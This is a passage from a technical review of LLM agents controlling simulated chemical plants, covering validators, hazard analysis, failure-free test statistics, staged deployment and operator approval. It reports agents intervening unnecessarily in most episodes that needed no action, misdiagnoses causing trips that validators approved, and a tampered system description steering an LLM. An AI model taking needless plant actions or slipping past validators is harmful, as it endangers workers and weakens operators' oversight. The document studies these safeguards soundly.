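- change one of nine setpoints
- switch on one of two protective components in the control system
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a 25% production cut
- do nothing
- order a shutdown

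The LLM could not move a valve directly. A validator checked the size and timing of each action. It also simulated setpoint changes and new protective components for six hours. The LLM could revise a rejected proposal once.

Alhazmi prepared 13 scenarios. In five, the ordinary control loops could handle the disturbance, and the LLM was supposed to leave the plant alone. In another five, the plant would trip on high reactor pressure unless something intervened. The remaining three required a change in product grade (the share of G in the product) that the ordinary loops could not achieve. Each scenario ran three times, with different measurement noise each time, for 48 simulated hours per run. This gave 39 episodes per configuration.

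The reference controller was a published control strategy, and the baseline was the same strategy with its composition trims and override loops switched off. The composition trims adjust the reactant feeds to maintain their composition and the product grade. The override loops cut production as the plant approaches a limit.

| Configuration | Episodes within limits | Trips | Correct cause named at least once | LLM cost per episode |
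|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24/39 | 15 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39/39 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39/39 | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38/39 | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37/39 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39/39 | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

Three of the 156 episodes with an LLM ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed an imbalance in the reactants as a sticking valve, and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the imbalance, switched on the composition trims and cut production in stages to keep the vessel levels under control. In another, GLM-5.2 intervened against a disturbance that needed no response and drained the stripper. In the third, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly and switched on the trims, but then changed its diagnosis and responded to a feed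 loss that had not happened, and the stripper overfilled.

The validator had approved every action that led to these trips. It checked one action at a time, using a model that did not include the actual disturbance. The trouble built up over a series of actions. In all three cases, the LLM could have ordered a shutdown but did not.

The LLMs intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no intervention, and one of these interventions caused a trip. The other 41 did no serious harm, but on a real plant operators would have to notice and understand each change.

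Alhazmi also ran Sonnet 5 at high effort without a validator, and the model again kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. This is good evidence that the model did not depend on the validator to filter out bad actions. It also means the experiment doesn't show how much protection the validator would give against a worse model.

The results show little about how much the LLM's behaviour varies, because Alhazmi changed only the measurement noise between runs and did not sample the LLM repeatedly under identical conditions. Even if the 15 dangerous episodes were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. They were probably not independent, since four of the five dangerous scenarios were variants of the same reactant imbalance. All the disturbances came from the simulator's own set, and Alhazmi injected no synthetic sensor or actuator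 faults.

### Comparison with good conventional control

The reasoning models beat the weakened baseline but only tied with the reference controller, which also kept the plant within its limits in every episode. Alhazmi had selected the dangerous scenarios so that the baseline would always trip and the reference controller never would. An LLM could therefore do no better than match the reference controller.

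A fixed rule table achieved the same result. It cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protective components when alarms persisted and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. The LLM and the rule table differed mainly in diagnosis. Sonnet 5 at high effort named the correct cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in two. This measure is generous because it counts an episode as correct if any of the LLM's answers matched. Its final answers were less accurate. A correct diagnosis could still help maintenance staff find the problem, but in this test it did not keep the plant running any better.

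The LLM's caution also reduced production. In the dangerous episodes, Sonnet 5 ran the reactant feed about 19% lower than the reference controller did. Peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa under Sonnet 5 and 2,797 kPa under the reference controller, both well below the limit of 3,000 kPa.

The LLM initially controlled product grade worse than the reference controller did. In one scenario it never reacted to a request for a lower grade, which left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then added the difference between target and actual grade to the summary, and the average error across all grade changes fell from 4.8 to 0.3 points, matching the reference controller. The model had already been receiving both grades, but evidently had to be given the difference explicitly. Alhazmi measured this improvement on the same scenarios that had exposed the problem, so it may not carry over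 to others.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, compared an LLM with a stronger opponent. The plant was a simulated 40-stage distillation column under model predictive control. In one configuration the controller kept fixed purity targets, and in another DeepSeek-V4-Flash could change the targets every five minutes. Rosenthal measured the integral of the absolute error,

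IAE = ∫ |e| dt

where e is the distance from the specified purity. The table gives the 95th percentile of this error, so lower values are better.

| Task | Fixed targets | LLM chooses targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification from a different operating condition | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Stay at the specification despite a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The LLM reduced the error by nearly two thirds on the first task and increased it tenfold on the second. The predictive controller relies on a simplified linear model that becomes inaccurate when the column is far from its target, so an LLM could help there by choosing different targets. The linear model works well near the specification, where changing the targets mostly makes control worse.

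The LLM's advantage may not be general. Rosenthal repeated the experiment with another model, Nemotron-3-Super, but only 33 of 800 runs of the first task finished, too few to confirm the advantage. The disturbances were changes in feed rate and composition, so neither model had to deal with broken equipment.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored perfectly in Alhazmi's test but did ten times worse than conventional control on one of Rosenthal's tasks. Much of the difference arises because Alhazmi checked whether the plant stayed within wide safety limits, while Rosenthal measured how closely it held its target.

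In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) keep the conventional control structure and assign one LLM operator to each feedback loop. In one version, fixed rules decide which loop has priority when two conflict, whatever the LLMs propose. They evaluated the design on the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days. The main benefit they emphasise is that the system records its decisions and the reasons for them in an operator's language. This record is useful for audits, but it does not show that the LLMs control the process better.

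### OperAItor

*OperAItor*, by Vyas and Mercangöz, tests recovery from broken equipment more directly. The simulated plant turns isopropanol into about four tonnes of acetone an hour. A heated reactor feeds a distillation column, and five pairs of pumps move the liquids, with one pump in each pair on standby. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, six of which stop the plant. The plant is hypothetical, because the researchers altered the reaction so that it could take place in liquid at a moderate temperature. The reaction absorbs heat, so the test does not include the runaway hazard of an exothermic reactor.

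The agent system first uses statistical methods to monitor 42 signals. A diagnosis module ranks the possible faults, and software looks up related equipment, limits and actions in a knowledge graph. A planning module suggests a response, and an LLM turns it into up to three commands. These can change setpoints or the feed rate, start a standby pump, or operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling.

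This experiment tested the diagnosis, which the small-module studies assumed was correct. At the first detection, a rule-based method ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario.

The 20 scenarios used ten faults, including four pump failures, a leaking drum, a biased pressure sensor and a loss of condenser cooling. Half of the scenarios combined two or three faults. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20.

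Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking a proposal:

- **No validation.** The software checked only that it could carry out the commands.
- **LLM judge.** A second call to the same model reviewed the proposal.
- **Digital twin.** The software simulated the proposal for 30 minutes.
- **ADMIT T0–T3.** Fixed rules applied the first four tiers of ADMITBench.
- **ADMIT T0–T4.** The software added a 30-minute simulation to those rules.

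In the first set of runs, GPT-5 nano made a new decision every five minutes while a fault persisted. In the second set, four models made decisions only after certain events, such as a new high-priority alarm. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Model | No validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
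| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every configuration had fewer stops than the plant without an agent, but no validator was consistently best. Validation helped GPT-5 nano most when it could intervene repeatedly, which gave it more chances to do harm. Validation made almost no difference to Qwen and Mistral. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

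ADMIT's rules helped Llama most. Without validation, Llama took no action in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With ADMIT T0–T3, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The rules may have helped by guiding the model rather than by blocking bad actions. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record ADMIT requires and the feedback after a rejection may have led the model to a usable command.

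The economic results mostly repeat the number of stops. Vyas and Mercangöz estimate that the faults cost $399,080 across the 20 scenarios if no agent intervenes. Of this, $360,000 comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 for each of the 18 stops. The best configuration saved $265,000 by avoiding 13 stops, and

13 × $20,000 = $260,000

of that was the charge itself. The percentage saved would therefore be very different on a plant where stops are cheap but lost production is expensive.

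The baseline is also weak, because it has neither an operator nor an automatic response to a failed pump. In eight of the 18 scenarios that stopped the plant, at least one pump had failed but there was no drum leak or loss of condenser cooling. Many real plants automatically start a standby pump when the main one fails, which might have prevented most of these eight stops. The results show that an LLM is better than no response, which is a much easier test than competing with ordinary automation.

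### Harmful actions and blocked recoveries

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still not know how its response will affect the rest of the plant. The agent that made the plant stop sooner by lowering the leaking drum's level setpoint could have made the same mistake even if it had known about the leak.

In another scenario, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost most of its capacity, and the reactor pressure rose. GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. Both were plausible responses to a vent fault, but they upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The column's drum ran low, and the plant stopped after about 237 minutes, when the vent was already working again. With the LLM judge, it stopped after about 246 minutes. The interventions still gained time, because the plant would have stopped after 178 minutes without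 an agent and with the fault left in place.

The digital twin found an action that kept the plant running, although it did not meet the validator's standard for full recovery. That standard requires alarms to clear and the monitoring statistics to return to normal, which may be impossible while the fault persists. In the repeated-decision runs, the validator accepted the first proposal under this standard in only 3% of decisions. When no proposal met the standard, the validator could choose the best one that improved on doing nothing. Without this fallback, it would have rejected the action that kept the plant running.

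Rosenthal's distillation tests show how a validator can prevent recovery. After a disturbance, the LLM sometimes adopted the column's drifting purity as its new target. A validator that simulated each target for 30 minutes accepted the early steps because each looked safe by itself. It later stopped the drift, which reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77. But when the LLM tried to return to the original specification, the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow, so the validator rejected the move and held the last accepted target, which had already drifted. A one-line change to the prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs that used it.

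The validator also treated the normal purity target as a safety limit. At one operating condition, the simulated purity was slightly over this limit before any disturbance, so the validator stopped all 50 runs at the first step. The mistake was in setting the limit, so a better LLM could not have fixed it.

Rules can also be too permissive. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted one deliberately inadmissible proposal for each of the 20 scenarios, and ADMIT blocked 12 and let eight through. The number of plant stops is a better measure of a validator than the number of proposals it rejects.

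### What the simulations add and leave out

The two main studies ask different questions, so their success rates are not comparable.

| | Alhazmi | *OperAItor* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Handle process disturbances and grade changes for 48 hours | Keep the plant running through equipment, sensor and process faults, usually for a few hours |
| Baseline | Control loops with two protective components switched off | Control loops with no operator or automatic standby start |
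| Stronger conventional comparison | Reference controller and rule table | None |
| LLM's authority | One setpoint, component, procedure or shutdown at a time | As many as three setpoint or equipment commands at a time |
| Success | No trip and no ordered shutdown | No plant stop, plus an economic score |

Together, the plant-wide tests go well beyond the small-module studies by including interactions between units, combined faults, uncertain diagnoses and actions whose effects take hours to appear. Their results make the high success rates on small modules look less reassuring, because the most serious mistakes involved parts of the plant away from the original fault.

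Neither study gives an agent credit for shutting down at the right time. Alhazmi counts an orderly shutdown as a failure. The *OperAItor* agent has no shutdown command, even though a shutdown may be the right response to the loss of condenser cooling. An agent trained or selected on such scores could keep a plant running too long.

The simulations also leave out much of what makes abnormal situations difficult for operators:

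- **Unknown faults.** Alhazmi's dangerous scenarios all had a remedy already built into the control system, and *OperAItor* draws its faults from a catalogue that the diagnosis module also uses. Alhazmi acknowledges that a situation with no prepared remedy would be a harder test.
- **Bad instruments.** *OperAItor* includes one biased pressure sensor, but its safety functions and digital twin read the true state of the plant. A shared sensor error therefore can't mislead them.
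- **Maintenance.** Every standby pump in *OperAItor* works when the agent starts it. On a real plant, the standby may be in pieces in the workshop, or someone may have bypassed a trip for testing.
- **Operators.** Neither study compares the agent with trained operators, and nobody else changes the simulated plant while the agent is working.

The tests also leave out decision time, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the plant while the LLM and validator worked. Mistral with the digital twin took 405 seconds per decision on average, while a failed reflux pump stops the plant after about 414 seconds. That would leave about nine seconds to detect the fault and get the standby pump running. GPT-5 nano with ADMIT T0–T3 took only 28 seconds, so the problem depends heavily on the model, the hardware and the validator.

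The *OperAItor* faults were also temporary. If a fault would have stopped the unattended plant, the researchers removed it at least ten minutes after that stop would have occurred. Some successful agents may therefore have only delayed a stop until the fault was removed, which is useful only if a repair is on its way.

### Trials on real equipment

Physical trials with LLMs have mostly used small equipment, such as the laboratory heaters described earlier. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) used the same type of heater kit in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*. Their LLM tunes a model predictive controller under human supervision, and the controller calculates the heater commands. *Reimagining Scientific Discovery Through LLM-Guided Digital Twins* (Rasheed, 2025) describes connecting an LLM to the control loop of a physical asset, alongside model predictive control and reinforcement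 learning.

A reinforcement learning system, not an LLM, has controlled part of an operating chemical plant for more than four years. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes the distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable and recover as much waste heat as possible. The system now makes these adjustments. According to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Yokogawa Electric Corporation and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm.

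The companies trained the system on a simulator built with plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. After that, the system controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. Operators could switch it off at any time.

In its first continuous run, in early 2022, the system operated for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. ENEOS reports that the system later cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control, and that it has stayed in routine use through planned shutdowns and maintenance. These figures come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article.

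The ENEOS system had more direct control over valves than the LLM agents in the plant-wide simulations, but its task was much narrower. It repeated one kind of adjustment during normal operation and did not have to diagnose a fault or choose how to recover from it. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, a 35-day run provides about 3,360 adjustments to observe. A recovery agent might not encounter a serious fault in that time.

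## Evidence needed before an agent controls a hazardous process

Before an agent acts on its own in a plant, engineers need to know how it could cause harm and how often it would. The published experiments mostly measured how often agents succeed. A hazard analysis starts from the possible harm and works back to the commands that could cause it, which shows engineers what to test.

### Four ways one command can be unsafe

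System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines as those that lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

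A command can be unsafe in four ways: a controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies these to a reactor with a toxic catalyst and water cooling. Closing the water valve is dangerous only while the catalyst valve is open, so the description of each unsafe command has to include its context. Engineers then turn each description into a constraint, for example that the computer must open the water valve within X seconds of opening the catalyst valve. Once they work out X from the process, they can test the constraint.

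The same analysis applies to an agent that lowers the stirred-tank reactor's inflow setpoint, where the main hazard is a temperature above the safety limit. The figures come from the earlier illustrative reactor, whose fouled jacket can cool at most 87.5% of the normal feed.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is rising, but the agent leaves the feed unchanged | Cut the connection to the LLM during a fouling fault | A timer outside the agent software starts the fallback |
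| Given wrongly | The agent cuts the feed only to 95% | Make the real loss of cooling larger than the digital twin assumes | Require spare cooling capacity in the simulation |
| Wrong time or order | The agent lowers the liquid level before the feed, which uncovers part of the jacket too early | Delay the agent's answers and swap the order of its commands | Give each command an expiry time and check the whole sequence |
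| Stopped too soon or held too long | The agent restores the feed while the jacket is still fouled | Send a false message that the fault has cleared | Raise the feed in small steps, and only after a person has confirmed the repair |

A feed cut that is too small belongs in the second row because the handbook classifies insufficient aircraft braking the same way. A feed cut made in response to a faulty temperature sensor also belongs there because it leaves unreacted material in an overcooled reactor. Testers can check for this by adding an error to the sensor reading. Holding the cut too long mainly reduces production, and STPA users can also define lost production as a loss.

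Each unsafe action can have several causes. The agent might fail to lower the feed because the fault report is wrong, the LLM service doesn't respond, or the validator rejects every useful proposal. A correct command can also have no effect if the inlet valve sticks, so the system should check that the measured flow has fallen, not just that the setpoint has changed.

The analysis also has to cover the software around the LLM. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to LLM tools for safety analysis and treats the LLM, the validator and the on-call engineer as controllers. It identifies hazards that could also occur in a recovery agent, such as an unlogged LLM call or a tampered system description that steers the result.

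*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found LLMs effective at exploring possible problems from an STPA checklist, with people reviewing the results. But if the model that will run the plant also drafts the hazard analysis, it may leave out the mistakes it tends to make.

### How STPA relates to HAZOP

Process plants already use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to the design to find departures from what the designers intended. For example, applying "less" to the coolant flow identifies a reduced flow, which can overheat the reactor. Applying these words to the agent's commands produces a list much like the one from STPA.

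Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, had one team use STPA and another use HAZOP on the same design. The teams found mostly similar scenarios. The main difference was that a HAZOP team assumes the intended design is safe and looks for deviations from it, whereas an STPA team can also find hazards that arise when everything works as designed. This matters for LLM agents because the validator had correctly applied its rules to every action in the three plant trips that LLMs caused or failed to prevent in Alhazmi's tests.

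The comparison was small, with three researchers on one team and two on the other, and it relied on their judgement. Thomas makes a stronger case for STPA, with examples such as a blood gas analyser for which a student found 175 accident causes, compared with 75 in an existing analysis. But Thomas helped to write the handbook, and a longer list is not necessarily better. A plant can use both methods by keeping its HAZOP, adding an STPA of the agent, and checking that each hazard in one has a counterpart or an explanation in the other. *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study* also describes CHAZOP, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, as a full examination of such a system.

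### What trials without failures prove

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3/n.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
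|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a target: 29 for one in 10, 299 for one in 100 and 2,995 for one in 1,000. HSE uses the first two rates for operators, with one failure in 10 demands as typical and one in 100 as the best case. An agent would therefore need 29 failure-free trials to show that it is about as reliable as HSE's typical operator. The mixing-module experiment had ten failure-free runs per fault, well short of 29 even if the runs were independent.

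If one trial fails, engineers need 473 trials instead of 299 to show that the failure probability is below 1%. If they respond by changing the prompt or the model, they have a different agent and should start counting again. They also can't keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, unless their statistical method allows for repeated checks. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses such a method and finds that it needs only moderately more trials.

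For very low failure rates, testing alone is impractical. The same paper calculates that about three billion clean runs would be needed to show fewer than one failure in a billion. The number falls if engineers can prove that some cases never fail and test only the rest. If the untested proof covers all but a share w of cases, and the failure probability within that share is p_R, the total is

p = w · p_R

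Nobody can currently prove that an LLM will always choose a safe setpoint, but fixed code, such as the validator, is easier to analyse. Suppose engineers prove that, in 90% of cases, the validator blocks every unsafe feed change. If 299 trials without a failure show that the failure probability in the other 10% is below 1%, the overall probability is below 0.1%. The proof still depends on the plant model being right.

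### Why repeated runs are not independent faults

Ten runs of one scenario show how consistently an agent handles that scenario, but give little evidence of how it handles a different fault. For example, an agent could recover from a failed pump every time but misdiagnose every leaking valve, and more pump trials would not reveal this.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, cites a standard formula for the cases in between. If there are m runs per scenario and their results have a correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is

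n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

The table applies this to two experiments in which no run failed.

| Experiment | Bound if ρ = 0 | Bound if ρ = 0.5 | Bound if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini on the mixing module, 5 faults × 10 runs | 5.8% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort on Tennessee Eastman, 13 scenarios × 3 runs | 7.4% | 14% | 21% |

These figures are approximate, because the formula was designed for the uncertainty of an average. The correlation is also unknown, since an experiment without failures can't show whether failures would cluster. The usual standard error doesn't help, because it is zero when every run succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against intervals based on it for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. With 100 runs, testing 100 different scenarios once each would usually be more informative about future faults than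 testing ten scenarios ten times each.

Each scenario should also occur about as often in the tests as in the plant. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real operating conditions. On the reactor, GPT-4o-mini failed in 10% of fouling runs, 60% of stuck-valve runs and none of the degraded-pump runs. The overall failure rate was 23% because the tests included equal numbers of each fault. It would be 10% in a plant where 70% of these faults were fouling, 25% were degraded pumps and 5% were stuck valves, and 33% in a plant where 30% were fouling, 20% were degraded pumps and 50% were stuck valves. Results should therefore be reported for each fault as well as overall, because a low overall failure rate can hide a dangerously high rate for one fault.

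Maintenance records can help estimate how often known faults occur, but not faults that have never happened. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) partly addresses this problem by calculating an upper bound on the probability that the next case will produce a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Testers stop once this bound is low enough. The Good–Turing estimate is a simpler, classical way to estimate the chance of a new kind of failure. If three kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 500 trials, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 3/500, or 0.6%. Neither method covers failures that the test scenarios can't produce. For example, trials in a simulator that always assumes a well-mixed reactor can't show what the agent does when the agitator loses its blades.

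### Searching for rare failures

Most random trials test easy cases. Suppose severe fouling makes up 1% of faults, and the agent fails in 10% of those cases and no others. Then 1,000 random trials would produce only one failure on average.

Importance sampling tests the severe cases more often and then corrects for this. If half of the 1,000 trials involve severe fouling, about 50 will fail. Severe cases are now 50 times as common as in the plant, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02:

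(50 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.001

The estimate is the same as before but is based on 50 failures instead of one. It is only as accurate as the assumption that severe fouling makes up 1% of faults.

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. For example, the temperature might come within 10 K of the limit in a tenth of runs. The software restarts variations of those runs from that point, and a tenth of them come within 5 K. A tenth of the next set cross the limit, which gives an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The method works well when danger builds up gradually, but it could miss a failure in which the agent suddenly switches on the wrong pump, because the temperature beforehand would not have marked that run as a near miss.

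An adversarial search looks for failures without estimating how common they are. An optimiser, or a second LLM, varies the size and timing of the fault, the sensor errors and the wording of maintenance notes. It keeps the combinations that bring the plant closest to its limit and varies them again. The search might find that the agent copes with fouling and with a sensor that reads 5 K too low, but not with both at once. Engineers can then fix that weakness. If the search finds no failures, the formula for clean trials doesn't apply, because the cases weren't chosen at random.

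Misra and colleagues recommend that future versions of ADMITBench have separate public, held-out and adversarial cases. The adversarial cases would include stale or conflicting evidence, plants close to a limit and ambiguous procedures. Held-out cases are necessary because, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes, developers may already have tuned a system to pass a zero-failure test.

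### From replay to limited control

A plant could introduce an agent in six stages, with the criteria for each agreed in advance. The table gives one possible version.

| Stage | Start when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Engineers have reviewed the hazard analysis and the knowledge graph | The validator accepts an action that investigators consider dangerous |
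| Simulation with deliberate model error | The agent passes all the replays | False acceptances exceed the agreed bound, or the fallback fails |
| Hardware in the loop | The agent meets its targets on unseen scenarios | The system misses a deadline, or a crash prevents the fallback from starting |
| Silent operation beside operators | The slowest answers still leave time for the fallback | Reviewers find a dangerous proposal, or the agent uses stale data |
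| Advice to operators | Proposals during silent operation meet the agreed standard | Operators accept too many wrong proposals in simulator exercises |
| Limited closed-loop authority | Operators perform at least as well with the advice as without it | The agent causes a trip, or the safety system faces more demands than the analysis allows |

Replaying recorded faults takes few resources and tests the agent on real plant data, including its gaps and noise. But if the agent proposes an action the operators didn't take, the record can't show what would have happened next, so a simulator or an expert has to judge the proposal. The plant's own unpublished incidents make better tests than famous accidents, whose investigation reports may be in the LLM's training data. Vyas and colleagues recommend repeating the replays after every model update and basing acceptance on whether the validator approves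 the agent's action, not on text similarity. This helps catch changes in behaviour, but it can't reveal a bad action that the validator wrongly approves.

In the second stage, the simulated plant should differ from the validator's digital twin. Testers could give it more fouling, slower valves, a biased sensor or a missing pipe, then measure how large each difference can get before the validator starts accepting unsafe actions. These tests wouldn't show how much a real plant differs from the simulation. Alhazmi states that no published study has quantified this gap for comparable LLM control.

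Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computers, networks and agent servers to a simulated process running in real time. Testers must not pause the simulation while the LLM generates its output, as some earlier experiments did. They should also disconnect the LLM service, restart the agent in the middle of a recovery, and delay the valve response.

During silent operation, the agent receives live data and records its proposals, but operators don't see them. This is a good way to find unnecessary interventions, which were common in Alhazmi's tests, although a full year without one is still compatible with a true rate of up to three per year. Serious faults are too rare for silent operation to measure recovery from them well. In a plant with four serious faults a year, collecting 29 would take more than seven years, and collecting 299 would take about 75 years. Similar plants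 could combine their results, but differences in equipment and maintenance would make the combined evidence harder to interpret.

When the agent first gets closed-loop authority, it could be allowed to lower the feed by up to 20% but not to raise it. Each command added later would need its own hazard analysis and tests. The six-month advisory stage at the ENEOS column would probably be too short for a recovery agent, because serious faults are much rarer than routine adjustments.

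### What to measure

Five measures cover the main ways the complete system could fail:

- False acceptance: the share of unsafe proposals that the validator accepts. A more accurate simulator or an independent engineer has to decide which proposals are unsafe.
- Trips caused: the number of trips that occur with the agent but not in an otherwise identical run without it. This should include runs in which nothing is wrong.
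- Recoveries missed: the share of recoverable faults that end in the fallback or a trip. An exhaustive search or a good conventional controller can help show which faults are recoverable.
- Time margin: the time left between the end of the agent's search and the latest moment at which the fallback would still work.
- Fallback success: the share of activations that bring the plant to a safe state, including those that start at the latest permitted moment.

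The first and third measures have to be read together, because a validator that rejects everything has no false acceptances but misses every recovery. The smallest time margins matter more than the average, since a system that usually leaves two minutes but occasionally leaves none isn't safe enough to rely on.

Faults that no permitted action can contain need a separate score, based on whether the agent orders a shutdown early enough. *R-BED* recommends measuring how much a safeguard such as the validator contributes by comparing otherwise identical tests with it on and off, as Alhazmi did.

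### Human approval as a safeguard

Many designs would require an operator to approve each action. Approval adds safety only if operators notice bad proposals in the time available, so the plant has to test the approval step like any other safeguard.

HSE's figure of one failure in ten demands describes operators responding to alarms in a well-designed system. It is not evidence that they would catch nine out of ten bad proposals from an agent, since that means judging a machine's persuasive recommendations rather than responding to alarms. For safety-related alarms, HSE relays a requirement to state and verify the operator's claimed workload and performance. The same requirement would make sense for approving an agent's actions.

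Overreliance, or automation bias, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Misra and colleagues warn that a confidently worded wrong answer could encourage it, and that operators might ignore a correct answer that sounds unsure. They say that only studies with operators can measure these effects, and ADMITBench doesn't measure them. There is therefore good reason to expect overreliance on recovery agents, but the experiments with these agents don't show how common it would be.

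An operator's mistakes may also coincide with the validator's. Suppose the validator accepts 2% of unsafe proposals and operators approve 10% of those they see. If the two were independent, 0.2% of unsafe proposals would get through. *R-BED* gives the limits when independence is unknown:

max(0, p_a + p_b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p_a, p_b)

Here the upper limit is 2%, the same as without an operator. This could happen if the operator judges a proposal by the digital twin's prediction, which has already misled the validator. An independent measurement would make the operator's approval more useful than a better explanation from the LLM would.

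Approval also takes time. The earlier time budget allowed 120 seconds, enough for four proposals that took up to 25 seconds each. If an operator needs a minute to check the final proposal, there is time for only two. During an alarm flood, the operator may need longer or miss the request. If no answer arrives in time, the system should start the fallback, because treating silence as approval would remove the safeguard when the operator is busiest.

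A training simulator can show how well operator approval works. Operators would handle the same kinds of fault without an agent, with correct advice and with deliberately wrong advice, in quiet conditions and during an alarm flood. Researchers would record how often operators accepted each kind of advice, how long they took and whether they checked another measurement. Some operators should see the LLM's explanation and others only the proposed action, to find out whether the explanation helps them spot mistakes or just makes them more trusting.

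The wrong proposals should be rare. If half of the proposals are wrong, operators will soon become suspicious and perform better than they would after months of good advice. But rare errors make the study long, because showing that operators miss fewer than one in ten wrong proposals takes at least 29 independent cases without a miss. Repeated cases with the same operator wouldn't be independent.

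### A compact assurance case

An assurance case sets out a safety claim, the evidence for it and the findings that would defeat it. For the first stage of closed-loop control, the claim could be that an agent allowed only to lower a particular reactor's inflow setpoint, by up to 20%, does not make hazardous events more frequent than they are with operators alone.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
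|---|---|---|
| Engineers have identified the ways this command could cause harm | STPA and HAZOP, reviewed by people who know the plant | An incident or near miss with a cause missing from both |
| Unsafe proposals rarely reach the plant | A bound on false acceptance from independent, unseen scenarios with model errors | The validator and the test simulator share an error, such as a pipe that no longer exists |
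| The fallback works whenever the agent gives up | Hardware tests for each fault, started at the latest permitted moment | A permitted action that leaves the fallback unable to stop the temperature rise |
| The agent doesn't overload the safety system | Paired simulations, then counts of interventions during silent operation and advice | More demands per year than the safety analysis assumes |
| Operators catch enough wrong proposals, if the case relies on approval | Simulator exercises with rare wrong advice and high workload | Operators approve wrong advice more often than the case assumes |
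| The tested system is the one in use | Records of the model, prompts, knowledge graph and validator versions | An unrecorded change to any of them or to the plant |

Every sub-claim has to hold, because strong evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another. Successful simulations, for example, can't make up for a fallback that fails on the real hardware. The plant should therefore decide in advance who may withdraw the agent's authority and what happens to a recovery already in progress. If an event invalidates a sub-claim, the agent could go back to giving advice, or to silent operation if its advice is the problem, until engineers have corrected the cause and repeated the affected tests.

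## Safety standards, law and control of changes

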